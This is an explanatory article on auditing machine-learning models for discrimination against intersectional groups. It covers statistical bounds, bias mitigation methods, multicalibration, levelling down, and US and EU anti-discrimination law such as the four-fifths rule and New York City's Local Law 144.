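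Medical researchers have the same difficulty with subgroups in clinical trials. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that shrinkage can predict results better than separate estimates, and notes that regulatory guidance also proposes it. This is a good argument for smoothing when the goal is the best guess for a typical subgroup, but an audit for discrimination has a different goal, so it should publish the unsmoothed rate and the group's size next to every smoothed rate.

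### Bounds that hold for every group at once

An auditor who tests 50 groups at the 5% level has a 92% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the coin-tossing bank. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, solve this problem with confidence bounds that are valid for all the groups together. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate each group's gap from a target, such as the overall rate.
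2. Resample the whole dataset with replacement several hundred times and recalculate every gap.
3. In each resample, find the largest error in any group, after scaling the errors so that small groups don't dominate.
4. Find the value t that this largest error exceeds in only 5% of resamples.

In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, the lower bound for a group that makes up a share P of the data is

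measured gap − t × s / √P

where s is the standard deviation of the outcome over everybody. For groups below a minimum share, 1% in their experiments, the bounds widen much faster. Because the method resamples everyone together, it takes account of overlaps, such as that between "women" and "black women", and is therefore less strict than a correction that ignores them.

A margin of error has to be wider to hold for every group at once than to hold for one. For 50 groups of 100, it grows from about 10 points either way to about 16. In simulations, Cherian and Candès tried to certify that a model was accurate enough in different parts of its data. With 100 records, they could certify only 15% of the parts that met the standard, but 74% when they had 1,600. Their 90% bounds held in 81% to 89% of the simulations because the guarantee is exact only for large samples.

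Cherian and Candès use a looser standard to flag groups as badly treated than to certify them as well treated, because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false certificate. For flags, they limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are wrong. To keep this rate at or below 10%, the auditor ranks the K groups from smallest p-value to largest, finds the last rank i at which the p-value is at most 0.10 × i / K, and flags every group up to that rank.

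They applied this method to 6,781 defendants in the COMPAS data, combining race, sex and age. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average. Among black defendants, too, the high rates were concentrated among the young, which a comparison of black and white defendants would not reveal. The method also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 because a high-risk label was less often correct for them. These results show that fine coding can still be useful after a careful correction for noise. But the proof behind the method assumes that every group keeps a fixed share of the data as the sample grows, so it offers little assurance about a group with only a handful of members.

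Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, recommend evaluating a model on as many groups as the auditor knows about, even if a coarser coding works better for training it. They leave the problem of noise in small groups to other researchers. Simultaneous bounds make their advice easier to follow, because an auditor can report every group and still show which differences are larger than chance would explain.

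### People recorded in the wrong group

All these methods assume that the data put each person in the right group. Errors distort the results for small groups the most, because even a small percentage of a large group can be as many people as the whole small group. Suppose a file covers 10,000 white people and 100 Native Americans, and a clerk records 1% of the white people as Native American. Half of the 200 people recorded as Native American are then white. If the true approval rates are 60% for white people and 40% for Native Americans, the recorded Native American rate is 50%, and the measured gap is 10 percentage points instead of 20. Collecting more data of the same quality would not correct this error.

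Some auditors have no record of race and infer it. A common US method uses a person's surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups, and the auditor weights each person by these probabilities. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, show that the resulting error depends on whether the mistakes in the probabilities are related to the outcomes and predictions, and that it is inversely proportional to the group's share of the relevant cases. Suppose the false negative rate is 30%, and the probabilities for one group are on average one percentage point too high among false negatives and one point too low among true positives. The group's measured rate is then wrong by less than one percentage point if the group makes up half of the truly positive cases, but by about eight points if it makes up 5%.

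The auditor usually cannot measure these mistakes without knowing people's actual race. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a range of plausible mistakes and reporting the resulting range of group rates.

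## Does correcting a model for two groups help the subgroups inside them?

Developers need a coding to reduce bias as well as to measure it. A mitigation method is designed to equalize rates between groups, and the coding determines which groups those are. If applicants are coded only as "white" or "non-white", the method can equalize the rates for those two groups and leave black applicants no better off.

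Take again the bank with 600 white, 250 Asian and 150 black applicants. Seven more approvals would raise the non-white approval rate to 60%, the same as the white rate. The effect on black applicants depends on who gets the seven loans:

| | White | Asian | Black | Violation, two groups | Violation, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 60% | 68% | 42% | 0.018 | 0.292 |
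| All seven loans go to Asian applicants | 60% | 70.8% | 42% | 0 | 0.300 |
| All seven loans go to black applicants | 60% | 68% | 46.7% | 0 | 0.222 |

Both corrections remove the violation under binary coding. The first makes the three-group violation slightly worse, because the overall approval rate rises and the rate for black applicants doesn't. The second reduces it, but the approval rate for black applicants is still 13 points below the rate for white applicants. A method designed to keep the model accurate will tend to approve the people who were already closest to approval, whichever subgroup they belong to.

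Mitigation methods intervene at one of three stages. Preprocessing methods change the training data, as label flipping does by altering some of the recorded outcomes. In-processing methods, such as fairret, change the training itself. Postprocessing methods change the finished model's output, for example by giving each group its own cut-off. Under binary coding, Asian and black applicants share a cut-off. Changing it moves both approval rates in the same direction, so no shared cut-off can bring both to 60% when one starts above 60% and the other below. If the bank approved 50% of each subgroup, a lower shared cut-off could help both.

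### Ten methods under three codings

Defrance and colleagues tested their ten methods, only two of which accept parallel coding, on the census data about public health insurance. For each coding, they set three limits on the violation and recorded the best AUC or accuracy that any setting of a method reached within each limit. The uncorrected model's AUC was 81.2%. These are some of the results for demographic parity, measured on the models' scores:

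| Method | Most detailed format it accepts | AUC within the binary limits | AUC within the parallel limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Categorical | 81.2% at all three | Met none of them |
| Fairret KL | Parallel | 81.2% at all three | 81.2% at all three |
| Exponentiated gradient | Categorical | 70.5% to 71.1% | 65.1% to 71.1% |
| Learning fair representations | Binary | Missed the tightest | 63.0% at all three |

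Label flipping met the limits under binary coding without any loss of performance. Under parallel coding, the uncorrected model's violation was 0.17, and no setting of label flipping reduced it to even the loosest limit, 0.16. The results for equal opportunity were similar. Three of the four preprocessing methods met no limit under parallel coding, although the loosest required reducing the violation only from 0.22 to 0.20.

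Fairret KL met every limit without any loss. This test suits it because it accepts parallel groups and works directly on scores. The same three researchers invented it and built the benchmark. Exponentiated gradient is designed for yes-or-no decisions, which helps explain its low AUC here.

Learning fair representations, the only method limited to two groups, met the parallel limits, but its AUC was 63.0%, not far above chance, and a model that barely distinguishes between people will also show little difference between groups.

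A postprocessing method called Error Parity did much better on yes-or-no decisions. It reduced the parallel violation to 0.10 or less and was 77.5% accurate, compared with 78.8% for the uncorrected model. Error Parity doesn't accept parallel coding, but it can set a separate cut-off for each combination of attributes. Equalizing the combinations also equalizes the groups on each axis, which is probably how Error Parity met the 0.10 limit.

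The comparison doesn't quite answer whether a two-group correction helps subgroups. The researchers configured each method for the coding under test where they could, so most of the parallel results don't come from models corrected for two groups. But their software records every model's violation under all three codings, so looking up the intersectional violations of the models corrected under binary coding would answer the question directly.

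A drop in measured accuracy means a model has become worse only if the labels are right. Defrance and colleagues checked this with data on 856 students that includes both each student's actual school result and a guess by people who saw some of the student's details. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses but more accurate when judged against the actual results.

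### Do finer labels in training give smaller gaps?

Wang and colleagues trained models on Californian census data that included white people, black people, and Asian and Pacific Islander people. They coded the last category in one of three ways during training: as a single group, as two groups (Asian and Pacific Islander), or as more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. Whichever coding they used, they measured the result as the largest difference in true positive rate between any two of the finest groups.

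The study tested an ordinary neural network and five mitigation methods on two tasks, predicting income and predicting whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. Training with the most detailed group labels did not always give the smallest gap. On the commute task, a method trained with only two groups had the smallest gap, 0.03.

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model can overfit a small group, which means that it learns accidents of the few people in the training data and then makes worse predictions for others. Some groups may also be so similar that the model loses nothing by treating them as one. They tested similarity separately by training models on equal numbers of people from a single group and measuring how well each model ranked black women:

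| Task | Trained on black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75% | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| Public insurance | 74% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Travel time | 67% | 63% | 64% | 59% |

The figures are AUCs, with margins of error of one or two points. Models trained on any group predicted income equally well for black women, so merging groups in training would make those predictions little worse. For travel time, a model trained on white men scored eight points lower for black women than one trained on black women.

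The best coding for training therefore depends on the task and the method, and developers have to find it by experiment. But postprocessing is more likely to benefit from fine groups, because it usually learns only one or two numbers per group, such as a cut-off, and so is less likely to overfit.

Some of the differences between codings may be due to chance. A group needed only 300 people and 30 positive cases to be included, and the researchers split these people between training, validation and test data, so even an average over five runs is noisy.

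### A game between a learner and an auditor

With a few dozen groups, a method can take the groups one by one. With every combination of many attributes, there are too many to list. Kearns and colleagues avoid listing them by setting two programs against each other. The Learner trains classifiers, and the Auditor searches for groups that they treat badly. In the version the researchers tested, each round has three steps:

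1. The Learner trains a classifier that minimizes its errors plus a penalty for each group the Auditor has found so far.
2. The Auditor takes all the classifiers trained so far and finds the group whose false positive rate deviates most from the overall rate, weighted by the group's size.
3. If this violation is above a tolerance γ, the Learner has to take the group into account in later rounds.

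The final model is the whole collection of classifiers, and the system picks one at random for each new case, so two identical applicants can get different decisions.

Kearns and colleagues prove that a slower version of the game ends with an error close to the lowest that any fair mixture of classifiers could achieve, and with no group's violation much above γ. The proof assumes that both programs solve their own tasks perfectly, which no fast method can guarantee. It also allows for a very large number of rounds:

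rounds = 4√n × ln(2/δ) / ν⁴

where n is the number of records, ν the margin of error and δ the chance of failure. For 1,994 records, a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 105 million rounds, each with many rounds of training inside it. The version in the three steps is much faster, but the researchers can prove only that it would succeed if it ran forever.

The game worked reasonably well when researchers tested it on 1,994 records of US communities. The models predicted which communities had a high rate of violent crime, and the Auditor could define groups by any weighted sum of 18 attributes, mostly related to race. Most runs had settled after 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from one with a 12% error rate and a violation of 0.025 to one with a 21% error rate and no violation, compared with a 30% error rate for always predicting low crime. A violation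 of 0.025 could mean a 10-point difference in false positive rate for a group whose truly negative cases make up a quarter of the data, or a larger difference for a smaller group.

Equalizing false positive rates on each attribute separately is a simpler method, but it can leave these groups unprotected. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained models this way on four datasets and then ran the Auditor on the results. It often found groups with substantial violations. The datasets had only 396 to 2,053 records, and the researchers measured the violations on the training records, so the violations might be larger or smaller for new people.

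The game has no clear advantage when there are only a few groups. On the income task, with four groups formed from race and sex, Wang and colleagues found that the largest gap was 13.9 points without correction, 6.7 with the game, and 2.8 with a method that gives some training examples more weight. Under every method they tried, the group with the highest share of high earners still ranked higher on average than the group with the lowest share.

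### Multicalibration

Multicalibration applies a similar idea to calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual outcome rates. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, gives the example of a hospital that uses a risk score to decide which patients get a follow-up visit. The score can be calibrated for all patients together and still be too high for one group and too low for another. Multicalibration requires it to be calibrated within every group on a list, including groups that overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the requirement in 2018, along with a method for meeting it:

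1. Divide the patients by group and by band of predicted risk.
2. Find a group and band where the average prediction is too far from the actual outcome rate.
3. Shift the predictions for those patients by the difference.
4. Repeat until every group and band is within the tolerance.

Correcting the model for black women can worsen its calibration for women overall, so the method has to keep checking the groups. To use the corrected model on new patients, the hospital saves the corrections and applies them in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

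Suppose 100 women and 100 men all have a score of 0.30, and 40 of the women and 20 of the men have the outcome. The score is calibrated overall, since 60 of 200 is 30%. The method changes the women's scores to 0.40 and the men's to 0.20, and the average squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.20. In general, correcting the scores of a share P of the patients by d reduces the average squared error by Pd². The corrections therefore don't reduce overall accuracy on this measure, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) emphasizes, although they make the model more complicated.

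The same formula shows that the method must stop. The squared error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0. If the method ignores group-and-band combinations with less than 5% of the patients and tolerates differences up to 0.05, each correction removes at least 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125, so there can be at most 8,000 corrections. This guarantee covers the data used for the corrections, but it holds only approximately for new patients, and only if there were enough data.

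The amount of data needed can be very large. Okoroafor reports that earlier methods that could handle huge collections of groups needed data proportional to at least 1/ε⁷, where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε multiplied the data by at least 128. Okoroafor's method needs roughly d/ε³, where d measures how complex the collection of groups is, so halving ε multiplies the data by about eight, and no method can improve on the exponent of three.

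Okoroafor also proves that, for some collections of groups, training a multicalibrated model is easier than calculating how far an existing model is from multicalibration. This matters to a regulator checking another organization's model, but less so when the list of groups is short, because the regulator can check each one in turn. Most practical methods work from such a list. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes this approach because it leaves every unlisted group unprotected.

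Multicalibration doesn't equalize positive rates or true positive rates. If one group really has a higher risk, its scores stay higher. Multicalibration suits a hospital that wants a score of 0.3 to mean the same for everybody, but a bank that wants equal approval rates needs a different method.

### Does multicalibration beat ordinary training?

Whether the correction helps subgroups depends on the kind of data and on the model. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration methods more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They looked at the group with the largest calibration error.

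For simple neural networks on tables of personal data, such as census and credit records, correction brought no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training. With medical expenditure data and logistic regression, the original method raised the worst group's error from 0.083 to 0.104. One reason is that the method needs data the model has not seen, which leaves less data for training. Mortgage data were a possible exception, with improvements of 0.03 to 0.07.

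The original method worked better on images and text, where it reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. But for a language model that detects toxic comments, it reduced the error from 0.06 to 0.043, while *isotonic regression*, a standard calibration method that ignores groups, reduced it to 0.032. This result is a reason for developers to try the simpler method first.

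*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains on tabular data. Its method, developed at Meta, repeatedly trains decision trees on a model's inputs and latest predictions. The user names the sensitive attributes but doesn't have to list the groups. On 11 datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56% on average over a very large set of groups, compared with 1.4% for the original method. It also scales better, taking about 20 microseconds per prediction with 1,000 groups, while the original method took about 5,000.

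The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tax and colleagues started from logistic regression, a simple model that adding decision trees can easily improve, so part of the gain may come from better modelling in general. They also measured the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration, which grows with the size of the dataset, while Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the error. On a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad reduced the error by 54%, only slightly more than the 51% achieved by the method from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025). That paper found that ordinary models sometimes already have low multicalibration error, but further correction generally reduces it.

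Meta now uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In live tests, it significantly outperformed standard calibration for 24 of 27 models. These tests measured performance over all users, so they show that the method is useful to the company but do not show that any subgroup benefited.

### Levelling down

A method can also close a gap by serving the better-off groups worse. The bank could bring the violation measured with three groups to 0 by approving 42% of each group. It would then refuse 108 white and 65 Asian applicants whom it now approves, and no black applicant would gain a loan. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this *levelling down* and argues that it is harmful because it takes something valuable from some people without giving it to anyone else. If the bank had a fixed amount to lend and moved 27 loans from other applicants to black applicants, enough to raise their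 approval rate to 60%, that would be redistribution rather than levelling down.

The extreme case is a classifier that gives everyone the same decision. Kearns and colleagues note that it satisfies all their fairness constraints, and they use this fact to guarantee that their game has a solution. The Learner tries to minimize error, so it normally chooses a different classifier, but no constraint rules this one out.

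Finer coding can make levelling down more likely. To equalize 48 groups, a method must close the gap between the group with the worst predictions and all the others. If that group is small, there may be too little data to improve its predictions, and the easiest way to close the gap is then to make everyone else's predictions worse.

Some researchers have changed the definition of fairness to prevent this. *Fair Without Leveling Down* includes the worse-off group's absolute result in its score, so a model scores worse if it harms that group while keeping the ratio between groups the same. But if the bank lowers every rate to 42%, the ratio improves and the worst rate stays the same, so any score that gives weight to both will still improve. A score based only on the worst-off group's rate wouldn't improve, but it wouldn't count the 173 lost loans as a harm either. Comparing every group's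 rate before and after the correction reveals both problems.

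## Which groups does the law tell an auditor to compare?

US federal guidelines call for parallel coding, New York City calls for both parallel and intersectional coding, and the EU's AI Act requires checks for bias without naming any groups. A hiring tool can therefore pass under one rule and look biased under another. Neither American rule lets an employer merge everyone who isn't white into one group.

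### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was closely related to the jobs, and both excluded black applicants more often than white ones. Lawyers call this effect *disparate impact*, and it can be unlawful even if the employer didn't intend it.

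The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the steps of a disparate-impact claim. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

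The statute doesn't specify how large the difference must be, but four federal agencies offered a rule of thumb in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the text published by the EEOC (2024), which enforces Title VII, regulators divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. They generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact.

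Suppose an employer hires at the same rates as the bank in earlier examples: 68% of Asian applicants, 60% of white applicants and 42% of black applicants. The ratio to the Asian rate is 0.88 for white applicants and 0.62 for black applicants, so the employer fails the test. With "white" and "non-white" as the only groups, the ratio would be 0.97.

The auditor always compares a group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, even if that group is not white or male. If the employer hired 50% of black applicants, their ratio to the white rate would be 0.83, above the limit, but their ratio to the Asian rate, the highest, would be 0.74, below it.

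The Guidelines tell employers to keep records by sex and for five racial and ethnic groups: black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. "Asian" includes Pacific Islanders, and combining these groups would have hidden Pacific Islanders' high rate of heart disease in Southern California.

The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) says that employers should compare men with women, and racial groups with each other, but need not compare subgroups such as black women and white men. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by sex or by race is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. This assumption may hold for many tests, but the checkerboard example shows that it can fail completely. The agencies added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may be a sign of discrimination.

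Employers need to check for adverse impact only in groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Regulators can then look at a longer period or at similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. In the agencies' example, an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If the employer had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the women's rate would have been twice the men's. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice.

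Under another provision, regulators usually don't examine the separate stages of hiring if the whole process has no adverse impact. An employer's software could reject too many black applicants, and the totals would still look equal if its interviewers favoured those who remained. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that an equal overall result is no defence against a claim about one stage. An auditor of a screening tool should therefore calculate the ratios for the tool itself. Archived guidance from the EEOC (2025) applied Title VII to algorithmic selection tools just as to older procedures.

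### Did the federal changes of 2025 and 2026 end the rule?

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact claims a low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the order's reason was that disparate impact liability all but presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. In December 2025, the department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law on discrimination in federally funded programmes, arguing that the law bans only intentional discrimination.

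On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make race-based decisions to avoid being sued. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a fire department promotion exam. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. In 2009, the Supreme Court found that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

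The dispute is mostly about the employer's defence. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact normally has to validate it, for example by showing that scores predict performance at work. The Office of Legal Counsel counts between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of study. The Office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are related to the job, and would leave only irrational or arbitrary practices open to challenge. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the stricter test in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and that the right legal test is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. The New Haven case shows that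 employers can react badly to a disparity, but a weak defence standard is also a problem, because an employer could keep an inaccurate tool as long as it had a plausible purpose.

Neither side discusses how the coding affects this argument. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that virtually every employment practice has an adverse impact on some protected group. Splitting a group can lower the smallest ratio but never raise it, so the objection becomes stronger as an auditor adds groups. A fixed limit of 0.8 is stricter with 14 groups than with two, even for the same decisions.

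The opinion also calls the categories "Asian" and "Hispanic" overbroad and arbitrary. Researchers who study subgroups make a similar complaint, but they want finer categories. The Office of Legal Counsel raises the point when discussing affirmative action, not measurement, and uses it to argue that the government should not encourage employers to take race into account. The opinion still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

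The opinion noted that the Guidelines were still in effect. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. Even on the agency's timetable, the four-fifths rule remains in effect through December 2026.

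The federal government has stopped using the Guidelines for its own hiring. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced that it was removing them from its regulations but would still require job-related selection procedures. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis gives July 31 as the effective date and expects little effect on private employers. Disparate impact remains in Title VII, so workers and state agencies can still bring claims, and courts may continue to find the Guidelines' methods persuasive.

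Employers could soon have to report less data as well. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to file an annual form, the EEO-1, that counts workers by sex, race and job category. In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending it, arguing that the burden outweighs the benefits (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency estimates the burden at 5.2 million hours and $273 million a year. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, also said that the form may encourage racial stereotyping and discrimination (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). LDF, a civil rights organization, and its allies reply that the reports reveal patterns worth investigating, such as companies where women and people of colour work mostly in junior roles (LDF, 2026).

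The proposal on selection records matters more for measuring a hiring tool. The EEO-1 counts only employees, and calculating a selection rate also requires counting the applicants the employer rejected.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires the intersectional comparison that federal agencies left optional. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

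The city's rules define the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, as the four-fifths rule does. The auditor must calculate it for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. The groups come from the EEO-1, for which NORC (2020) lists two sexes and seven categories of race and ethnicity, including "two or more races", so there are 14 combined groups.

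Suppose a tool screens 1,015 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 508 | 252 | 49.6% | 1.00 |
| Women | 507 | 233 | 46.0% | 0.93 |
| White | 800 | 400 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 82 | 41% | 0.82 |
| Native American | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.40 |
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
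| Black women | 100 | 32 | 32% | 0.64 |

The ratios for women and for black applicants are both above 0.8, so an employer that checked sex and race only separately would find no adverse impact. Among the combined groups in the last four rows, the tool selects black women at less than two thirds of the rate of everyone else.

The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Native American applicants make up 1.5%, so the auditor may omit their ratio of 0.40. The summary must still give the number of applicants in the category, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for the omission, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

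A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small, because noise depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the total. If a tool screened 100,000 people, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,999, even though the standard error of its selection rate would be only about one percentage point, but in an audit of 100 people the auditor would have to include a group of two. The 2% limit also affects combined groups more than broad ones. If a racial group makes up 3% of applicants and half of them are women, the auditor must include the group in the table for race but can drop both halves from the combined table, because each is only 1.5% of applicants.

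When a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can miss bias at the cut-off that employers use. If a company interviews only the top 5%, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while members of one group hardly ever get an interview.

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the table above and keep using the tool, although the results might help someone bring a discrimination claim. The law also doesn't require any comparison by age or disability.

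Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, and the city's rules cover only tools that largely determine or override human decisions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no report usually can't tell why.

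In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city's law requires a more demanding coding than the federal government does, but the public has learned little from it because there are so few reports.

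Local Law 144 defines its groups using the categories that federal rules require employers to report on the EEO-1. If the EEOC ends that requirement, the city may have to write its own list.

### Official categories for race and sex

Title VII does not define race, and the EEOC's compliance manual on race discrimination relies on the federal government's standard categories for collecting data. The version it lists has five races and a separate ethnicity, "Hispanic or Latino". The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the standard, describes these categories as social and political constructs.

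In March 2024, the office combined race and ethnicity into one question and added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, so an audit that adopts the new list can examine this group separately from white people. The revision also requires agencies to collect finer categories, such as Chinese, Filipino and Asian Indian, unless they can justify an exemption. The differences researchers found among patients in Boston and California are a strong argument for collecting these finer categories.

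People can choose several categories, and the revision lets agencies report these answers in more than one way. An agency can place everyone who chose more than one category in a single multiracial group, so that each person counts once. It can also count each person in every category they chose, so the groups overlap and their sizes add up to more than the population. The two methods can produce different rates for black people from the same answers.

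Arab American organizations had campaigned for the new category because they wanted Arab Americans to be visible in official data. Some Afro-Latino researchers objected to the combined question because they feared that people who are both black and Hispanic would tick only "Hispanic", which would lower the count of black Latinos.

Agencies originally had until March 2029 to adopt the revised standard. In September 2025, the office gave them another six months, and that December one of its officials said it was reviewing the revision. An auditor who needs comparable figures over several years should keep the detailed answers, since detailed categories can be merged to fit either standard but broad ones can't be split.

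Federal policy on sex moved towards fewer categories. An executive order of January 20, 2025 recognizes only two sexes, male and female, and treats them as unchangeable. It requires agencies to remove questions about gender identity from their forms. Its stated aims are to protect women's single-sex spaces and keep official language accurate. Critics, including civil rights groups and researchers who study transgender people, object that the government will no longer be able to track how transgender and non-binary people fare.

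On measurement, the critics' point is hard to rebut. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being transgender is sex discrimination under Title VII. The law therefore protects a group that auditors cannot identify in a file with only two values for sex. An auditor could keep the sex column and add a separate one for gender identity, which would preserve the comparison between women and men that supporters of the order want.

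### Combined discrimination in court

How race and sex are coded can decide a lawsuit. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five black women sued over a policy of laying off the most recently hired workers first. The company had hired no black women at its St. Louis plant before 1964, and those hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. The federal trial court refused to consider black women as a group. It rejected the sex discrimination claim because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join a separate case against General Motors about race alone.

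The court worried that the alternative would create new protected groups without limit, governed only by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The number of combinations does grow quickly, but that doesn't require a court to ignore one when people bring evidence about it. In 1977, an appeals court upheld the seniority system for other reasons and said it did not fully agree with the trial court's reasoning on race and sex.

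Crenshaw's 1989 article, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, criticizes this decision and two others. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* (1983), a black woman tried to use statistics about all women and all black workers. The court doubted that she could represent white women and limited her to statistics on black women, who were too few to prove a disparity. In *Payne v. Travenol* (1982), the court did not let black women represent black men, even though the women had proved race discrimination. Crenshaw argues that courts treated black women as too different to represent women or black people in general, but not different enough to bring a claim of their own.

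The *Moore* case shows that intersectional coding can identify the right group for a plaintiff but leave too little data about it. If a court allows only the combined group's figures, some real discrimination becomes impossible to prove, so the court should also consider figures for the broader groups.

Other US courts soon accepted combined claims. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), an appeals court held that discrimination against black women can exist even if the employer treats black men and white women fairly. The EEOC takes the same position in its compliance manual, but the federal Guidelines don't require employers to look for this kind of discrimination.

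The EU's highest court took a narrower view in *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016). David Parris, a lecturer, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. The college's scheme paid one only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris turned 60 in 2006, and Ireland did not recognize same-sex partnerships until 2011, so he could not have met the condition there.

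The court found no discrimination based on sexual orientation, because the age limit applied to everybody and EU law let each country decide whether and when to recognize same-sex partnerships. It found no age discrimination, because EU law allows pension schemes to set age limits. It then held that two grounds combined cannot amount to discrimination if neither does alone. Advocate General Kokott, the court's legal adviser, had recommended the opposite result.

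Kanubala and Valera cite *Parris* as an example of discrimination that exists only when grounds are combined. Strictly, it is closer to compounded discrimination, because the rule excluded only older gay employees, and a statistical audit that tested age and sexual orientation separately could have detected part of the effect. The court rejected the claim on each ground because the law permitted the rule, so a finer measurement would not have changed the ruling.

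Later EU law goes further, at least for pay. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to adopt by June 2026, defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as ethnic origin or disability. But this definition does not oblige employers to collect data on any ground except sex. A company must report the pay gap between women and men, but a disabled woman who suspects that the gap is larger for disabled women will probably need evidence from another source.

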